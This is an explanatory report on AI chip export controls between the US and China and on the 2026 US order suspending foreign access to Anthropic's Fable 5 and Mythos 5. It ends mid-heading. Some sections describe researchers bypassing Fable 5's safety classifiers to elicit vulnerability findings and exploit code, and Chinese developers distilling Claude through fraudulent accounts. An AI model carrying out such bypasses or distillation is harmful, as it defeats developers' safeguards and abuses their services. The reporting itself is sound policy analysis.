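Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters in May 2025, and China about 15%. The figures came from a list that covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about theirs. Epoch AI also sorted the clusters by location, so a cluster that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia counted as Malaysian. It later estimated that five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. That would leave less than 29% for Chinese companies, because the remainder also includes xAI, smaller American cloud companies and everyone else.

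The controls account for only part of the difference, because American companies also spend much more. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years, while Amazon's capital spending exceeded $100 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought the best chips, but nobody can tell how much more.

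The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that since 2023, Chinese developers had taken seven months on average to match the best American models, with a range of four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026.

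These measurements suggest that the controls have not kept Chinese firms far from the frontier. They cannot show how large the gap would have been without the controls, which began in October 2022, before most of the models in the comparison existed. Talent, data, spending and copying also affect the gap. The controls' effect is also delayed, because Chinese companies could legally buy A800 and H800 chips until late 2023 and kept using them for years afterwards.

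Benchmarks also don't measure how many customers a developer can serve, which matters to a business. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited its service for the larger version. It expected to cut the price once Huawei's new machines became available in volume.

### How Chinese firms adapted

Some companies bought chips before they needed them. High-Flyer, the investment fund that created DeepSeek, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first controls. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024. BIS tightened the rules two months later. A stockpile delays the effect of new controls, but it loses value as competitors move to faster chips.

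Renting abroad gave Chinese companies access to those faster chips. Reuters reviewed the internal records of the Singapore company Megaspeed and found contracts worth $13.3 billion in 2024 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about $3.45 million per system. That is close to the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks, and each chip had the B200's TPP of 36,000, the order came to:

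440 × 72 = 31,680 chips

31,680 × 36,000 ≈ 1.14 billion TPP

This is about 95 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule and nearly three-quarters of the computing power of xAI's Colossus cluster when it opened. Another entry recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. Some agreements covered computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The records did not identify the final users, so they do not show how much of the computing power Alibaba used to train its own models.

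Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. DeepSeek's V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of parameters (the numbers set during training) and leaves the rest idle. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each piece. DeepSeek also did much of the training in a faster 8-bit number format. On 23 November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two trillion to three trillion parameters, The Business Times reported. Such methods reduce the harm from a chip shortage but do not eliminate it, because American developers can use published methods too, and on more chips.

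Chinese chips have so far replaced Nvidia's more easily for running models than for training them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Training is harder to move because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run. Some developers have trained models on Chinese chips on a smaller scale. In January 2026 Z.AI, which the United States had put on the Entity List a year earlier, released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

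A few companies moved abroad. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A company that moves both its headquarters and its parent company out of China has a stronger case than a subsidiary such as Apex that the chip rules don't apply to it, but it may leave Chinese customers and staff behind.

### Copying American models

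A developer can also make up for missing chips through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. The developer still has to pay for its model's basic training, but it avoids much of the trial and error involved in teaching a model to reason or write software. AI firms routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service, which export controls on chips do not prevent.

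In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In an April memo, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share information about their methods with American developers.

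The argument sharpened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described the model as approaching the performance of leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, offered another explanation, alleging that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, used more of them in Thailand, and distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Kratsios (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

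If Kratsios is right, Moonshot relied on American technology twice, so Kimi K3 is poor evidence that Chinese firms can do without it. The model would instead show how much of that technology a developer could obtain despite the controls. Using GB300s in Thailand may also have been legal under export law, because BIS did not yet control rentals in July 2026.

The American response to distillation has come mostly from the AI firms, which look for suspicious accounts and block them. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources said these safeguards have become more effective and were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was delayed. If so, an American firm's control over its own accounts slowed a Chinese developer before the new rental rule could have had much effect. Blocking accounts also makes the effect of chip controls harder to measure, because developers that lose rented chips are losing a source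 of training data at about the same time.

### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government has also kept Nvidia chips from Chinese developers. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, soon after Washington had agreed to let the company sell the chip again. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

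Roughly 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, equivalent to about six Colossus clusters at their original size. Beijing's approval requirement, as well as American controls, therefore contributed substantially to Chinese firms' shortage of computing power in late 2026.

Washington may still share responsibility for Beijing's policy. The United States had already reversed its position on the H20 twice in 2025, and a government that expects another cut-off has a reason to accept a shortage now so that it has domestic suppliers later. But China's push for its own chips began before the controls. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, and Huawei introduced its first Ascend chips in 2018.

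### Smuggled chips and criminal cases

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from scattered press reports and market information. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened controls on the H20 in April 2025.

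If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they came to about 2.2 billion TPP. Apex's one order for 440 systems came to about half that total, if the systems were full racks, and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong came to more than four times that total. These rough comparisons suggest that rental rules and Beijing's import policy can change Chinese firms' computing power at least as much as a crackdown on smugglers can.

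Prosecutors have brought several large cases:

- Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which they had allegedly obtained by lying about who would use them.
- In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over exports of about 400 A100s to China. The group allegedly used a Florida company that presented itself as a property business.
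- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers removed Nvidia's labels and put on those of an invented brand. President Trump announced his decision to allow H200 sales the same day.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allegedly sent many of the servers on to China and set up dummy machines to deceive inspectors. The indictment did not charge Super Micro itself.

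The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that by November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that the two countries were stepping up their inquiries and that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers.

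Most of these cases concern middlemen. Prosecutors can more easily prove that an exporter lied on a form than that a Chinese AI developer knew where its chips came from, and they can rarely arrest anyone in China. The direct legal risk therefore falls mainly on traders, server makers and data-centre operators, while the developer risks losing its supply of chips.

### How the Megaspeed inquiry reached Nvidia

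Nvidia's own management had to deal with the issue in the case of Megaspeed. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to the Commerce and Justice Departments. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

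Investigators want to know whether chips supplied through Megaspeed reached China. American rules allowed companies to rent out chips that stayed abroad, according to Estrada's *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (2026). Reuters found no evidence in Megaspeed's records that hardware had reached China. Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. That link alone does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

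On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang. Some American officials suspect she had ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify the reports of espionage, and Beijing rejects them, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company.

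Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% when trading opened that day and closed 4.3% lower, while AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reported that Nvidia lost 12.75% over the five trading days to 13 November, while the main American indexes rose. Investors seem to have expected trouble for Nvidia rather than for AI chips in general. Nvidia had also suddenly lost its CEO since 1993, so the fall does not measure what export controls cost the company. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, according to AsiaOne.

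On 17 November Nvidia's board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Nvidia said the committee's three directors would meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. The company's existing security and trade-compliance teams would report to the committee, and to the interim chief executive on day-to-day matters. Estrada noted that Nvidia had no chief compliance officer, although another board committee already oversaw trade compliance. The new committee gives export controls more of the directors' attention, but whether it prevents diversion depends on how closely Nvidia checks who owns its customers and where its chips go after the first sale.

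The affair also exposed a dispute inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said. He added that if Nvidia were a bank with the same compliance record, a regulator would already be inside the company and many executives would have lost their jobs. By that comparison, an ordinary regulator can be harsher on a company's managers than export officials are. BIS can fine a supplier or stop its exports, but it does not supervise the supplier day to day, as a bank regulator does.

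Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. BIS listed six other companies at the same time, including Apex. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any diversion had occurred. Alibaba disputes the listing and says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. BIS could cut off both companies' supplies on the basis of risk, without the proof of an offence that a criminal court would need to punish them.

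The controls also affected suppliers that nobody had accused of smuggling. AMD said in April 2025 that the new licence requirement for its main AI chip for China could cost it up to $800 million. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones after the November 2026 rule. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 later in November. That fits a loss of Chinese demand, but one price index over a few weeks is weak evidence of the cause.

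### Slower developers or faster substitutes

Supporters of the controls say they slow Chinese AI firms, while critics say they speed up the growth of Chinese chipmakers, and both can be right. Chinese developers get computing power from legally imported, rented, smuggled and domestic chips. The controls reduce legal imports and rentals, which gives buyers a reason to seek more smuggled and domestic chips. The controls slow a developer as long as these extra chips provide less computing power than it has lost.

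Critics of the controls can point to Huawei's growth. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC later estimated that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 AI accelerator cards in 2025, and that Chinese suppliers had 41% of their home market. Huawei's own production accounts for only part of those shipments, because it had also obtained a large number of processors from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC discovered the connection and stopped supplying them.

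A count of cards is also a poor measure of computing power, because a typical Chinese card is slower than a Blackwell chip. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chip output that year had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to about 2% in 2027. McGuire supports the controls, and his forecast relies on Huawei's published plans and assumptions about its production. Even if Huawei made several times as many chips as he expected, it would remain far behind Nvidia.

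BIS's restrictions on finished chips push Chinese buyers toward Huawei, but its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. The critics' argument would be much stronger if the United States sold China the machines but not the chips.

The evidence so far suggests that the controls have slowed some Chinese developers by months and limited how many customers they can serve, without keeping them from releasing competitive models. Domestic chips have made up for part of the loss, mainly in running models. Over a longer period the balance could change, and these observations would help to show which effect is larger:

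| What to observe | If the controls mainly slow developers | If they mainly speed up substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power that Chinese developers can use, including rentals | Falls further behind the American total | Grows fast enough to replace the lost Nvidia supply |
| Chips used to train flagship models | Nvidia's, wherever developers can get them | Domestic chips, even where Nvidia's are available |
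| Release dates after November 2026 | Firms that relied on rentals fall further behind schedule than others | Rental-dependent firms soon keep pace using domestic chips |
| Huawei's sales abroad | Few, because customers in China need all it can make | Huawei takes customers from Nvidia in other countries |

If Beijing forbids imports of the H200, a developer's use of Huawei chips doesn't show that it prefers them. Release dates may be more informative, because the November rule restricted rentals on a known date without directly changing what developers already owned. But American firms were tightening their safeguards against distillation in the same months, so a delay at Moonshot alone would be weak evidence of the rule's effect. The loss of rented chips is the more likely cause if Moonshot and other heavy users of overseas rentals fall further behind schedule than developers that rented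 little but relied as much on distillation.

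## Export controls on AI models themselves

Governments can restrict a trained model as well as the chips that run it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic as the first enforcement of US export controls against access to an AI model. Although the order covered only use by foreigners, it took two models offline worldwide.

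### What counts as exporting a model

A developer can share a model with foreigners in three ways. It can send the weights abroad, which lets the recipient run the model without the developer's help. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let foreign customers use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other companies' software. Or it can let a foreign employee work on the model in an office in California.

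US export law covers goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Rozenshtein argues that model weights fit best under "technology" because they are the technology itself. A company that sends weights to Brazil has exported them in the ordinary sense. But until 2025 no entry on the control list named weights, so a company generally needed a licence to export them only for embargoed countries, restricted users or forbidden uses.

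Letting a foreign employee in the United States copy or inspect the weights is a deemed export, because the employee receives the same technology. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Export controls may not cover hosted access to AI models. BIS had long held that using software in the cloud was not an export, and Harvard Law Review finds further support for that view in the regulations. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

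The Commerce Department could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that access to a model may give away part of the technology, because customers can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But if the chance of reconstructing source code does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every chat a controlled release. Second, it could argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Export law controls some software for carrying out cyberattacks, and this could extend to an answer that a foreign user needs to develop such software. That argument applies much better to working attack code than to a translated letter, so it supports limits on particular answers rather than on all use of a model.

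US officials have treated the three cases differently at different times:

| Activity | General rules | January 2025 control on weights | June 2026 order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending weights abroad | An export, but usually no licence | Licence for the most advanced closed models | Licence for every destination |
| Letting foreigners use a hosted model | Not an export | No new limits | Licence for every foreign national, including those in the US |
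| Letting foreign staff work with weights in the US | A deemed export, but usually no licence | Exempt at American and allied companies | Licence, even for Anthropic's own staff |

### The 2025 control on weights

BIS first added model weights to the control list in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under classification number 4E091. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

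An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a typical figure for large training runs, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. On 100,000 of them, the size of xAI's Colossus cluster when it opened, reaching the threshold would take about a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 100,000) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures. But as training methods improve, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models.

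BIS chose to control weights because losing them is permanent. A thief who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, run the model without supervision and send copies anywhere. BIS therefore planned to refuse licences for most of the world by default. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could use an exception if they met security conditions. The exception extended to data centres in third countries such as Brazil, but not to those in China or any other arms-embargoed country. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

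Several exemptions narrowed the control. It did not apply to published weights, and BIS knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations. A company could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the original amount, whichever was higher. Closed models no more capable than the best open one were exempt too, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. A strong open release from a Chinese developer would therefore have freed some American closed models from the control.

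BIS chose not to restrict hosted access. It reasoned that foreigners could benefit from a model through an API while the weights stayed in a secure place, and that the developer could keep its safeguards in force and block users who misused the model.

The control had no practical effect, because the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. As Morrison Foerster notes, the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, although Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both write as though the rule ended when the administration dropped it or earlier. The government therefore still had a published entry for weights during the Anthropic dispute, but it had promised not to enforce that entry and restricted hosted access by letter instead.

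### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend software against attack.

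The dispute began with researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Neither of Anthropic's two public statements on the episode mentions such a request.

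Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. From then on, it needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign national access. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

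BIS acted through an "is informed" letter, in which Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

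Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind that fear. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

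Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Customers could still use the company's older, less capable models.

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The licence requirement depended on a user's nationality, but AI companies mostly have information about location. An internet address or a payment card can suggest that someone is in Ohio, but not whether that person is a citizen, a permanent resident or a student from India. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

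Business accounts make the problem harder because an American company may pay for an account that staff in several countries use, or may build the model into a product for its own customers. Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of people it had no direct relationship with. It would also have had to keep its own foreign employees away from the two models. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

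Mistakes could be expensive. BIS can impose civil penalties for an export violation even when the company did not know that it was breaking the rules, a standard called strict liability. The statutory maximum is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Suppose that a service has ten million foreign users and its screening wrongly admits one in every thousand:

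10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 users

10,000 × $300,000 = $3 billion

This assumes a single violation per user, and BIS rarely seeks the maximum. But a company that has just received a personal warning from the Commerce Secretary cannot count on leniency, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful violations. Shutting down removed the legal risk at once but meant losing business.

A narrower shutdown of Fable 5 was probably impossible in 90 minutes. Blocking access by country would have been quick but would not have met the order, which covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Checking identity documents would have met it for individual customers. Some cloud services for defence contractors already limit access to Americans, but they do so for organisations they have vetted in advance, not for a consumer product with millions of users.

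With more time, Anthropic could have restored access in stages. Mythos 5 was the easier of the two models to restore because it had few users, all of them known organisations. The Commerce Department took that route two weeks later by approving a list of trusted organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* shows that the department also exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement, so the organisations could use the model without sorting staff by nationality. This suggests that the original condition was hard to apply even in a small, vetted group.

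The government could also have written a narrower order that covered only users in China, Russia and the other countries named in section 744.22. That would have matched the risk that Lutnick described, and Anthropic could have enforced much of it by checking users' locations. Determined users can hide their location, so officials worried about intelligence services had some reason to go further. But a worldwide ban on foreign nationals did not solve that problem, since someone who can fake a location may also be able to fake an identity.

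Some officials may have wanted a worldwide shutdown. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That aim had little to do with whether users were foreign. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the focus on foreign nationals probably came from the only legal tool immediately available. If so, officials used export law to recall a product at home because they had no quick way to order a recall directly.

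### How the models came back

Lutnick lifted the restriction in two further letters. On 26 June, after daily talks, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees. He wrote that he had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That letter did not lift the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

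The licence requirement lasted 18 days, while Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19. The first approved users of Mythos 5 waited about two weeks. Other Glasswing partners waited longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for partners at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 after dropping the formal requirement.

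Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also wrongly flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, a problem that continued after the shutdown ended.

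Anthropic made several commitments to the government as well:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will promptly investigate significant bypasses and tell the government about them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
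- It will work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic presented these as commitments, some of them extensions of earlier work, and not as terms of a licence. But in explaining why the Commerce Department was easing the restriction, the 26 June letter mentioned a promise to work with the government on standards and releases. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick later said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American statute requires the government to approve a model before its release, but an export order had much the same effect for these two models.

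Anthropic did not say in either of its statements how much money it lost. Lost sales may have been modest, because the models returned in less than three weeks and customers could use older ones in the meantime. Anthropic also had to use staff time and computing power on the settlement, and its customers learned that the company's best product could disappear in an evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality, which cost money to build even if the government never sends another letter.

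### The arguments over the order

The government's case starts with the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a complete failure of those safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos 5. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had used export controls only after it refused.

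*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the legal version of this case. Export controls have long covered software and know-how as well as goods. If officials believe that a bypass could put dangerous capabilities in foreign hands, it is cautious to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. The model can come back online in a few weeks, but officials cannot recall attack code that a foreign intelligence service already has.

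Anthropic replied that the bypass had produced nothing dangerous. In its tests, older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If so, a Chinese intelligence service gained nothing from Fable 5 that it could not get from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But its account is specific enough for other researchers to check, and the government has not published a competing technical analysis.

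Fable's classifiers were also designed to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, so a user could bypass them and still get only a harmless answer. Anthropic said Amazon's technique was this kind of bypass, not a "universal" one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It said no one had found a universal bypass of Fable 5, though it expected someone eventually might. It also objected more broadly that every model on the market has narrow bypasses, so a government that recalled a model for each one would stop almost all releases.

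Critics of the order also worried about its effect on people who defend software. Organisations in Project Glasswing lost their best tool for finding flaws so that they could be repaired. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said the Amazon team had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt defenders, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. Of these harms, the harm to defenders is the easiest to establish, because they lost access to both models. Any gain by Chinese companies is hard to measure over only eighteen days.

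The government's defenders understate the legal objections to the Anthropic letter. BIS had often sent "is informed" letters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that they usually concerned sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown calls this scope unprecedented because the provision on military intelligence is tied to specific countries. It also notes that the letter did not identify which controlled product the models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on that link.

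The interim power over emerging technology raises a procedural question. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

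Some also suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over its exclusion from military supply, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This evidence is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it, because Amazon's report concerned Fable 5 and no other company's model.

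The government's best argument is that it had to act on incomplete information on 12 June. That could justify a short pause while experts tested the bypass, but the argument weakens with each further day, especially if the same tests worked on models that anyone could already use. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release if a statute sets a fair and transparent process. Mayer Brown suggests that, under existing law, BIS could place models with defined abilities in a temporary category on the control list, classification 0Y521, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance. BIS had not created such a category for models by the time of its November rule, which dealt with chips and data centres.

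### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. China had used an export-control list in August 2020 to restrict exports of the kind of recommendation algorithm behind TikTok, which gave Beijing a means of blocking a sale of the app's American business.

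The draft covers putting a restricted model on computers overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and would give open-source exports a simpler licensing process. The simpler process matters a lot in China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have won foreign users largely by publishing their weights. Their existing releases are exempt, but a developer might need permission for its next one, depending on how the ministry words the final list.

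Until that list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with the government in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An AI firm may therefore have to plan a foreign deployment around rules that could still change.

The draft treats hosted access much as the American rule of January 2025 did, and almost the opposite of how the American order to Anthropic did. The draft would not restrict Moonshot from serving a customer in Paris from a data centre in China, but Moonshot would need a licence to put a restricted model's weights in a data centre in Singapore to serve the same customer. The order to Anthropic, while it was in force, covered the company's foreign customers even if the model never left a server in Virginia.

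The Chinese proposal is also broader because it would apply to a list of technologies and every company that exports them, while the American order concerned two models from one company. But Chinese firms can read the draft and plan for it, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction from a confidential letter on a Friday evening.

Both governments' rules can also apply to the same overseas data centre. A Chinese developer that wants to run a model in Malaysia on a large number of Nvidia chips now faces an American licence requirement for the chips. If the draft becomes law and the model is on the list, the developer will also need a Chinese licence for the weights. It could avoid both requirements by serving foreign customers from China, but only if it has enough computing power there.

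## Exclusion from military supply as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. This went further than buying elsewhere, which a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually do. A federal judge in San Francisco set aside the § 3252 designation in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the § 4713 designation in September, so the Pentagon can still exclude the company.

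### What each law counts as a risk

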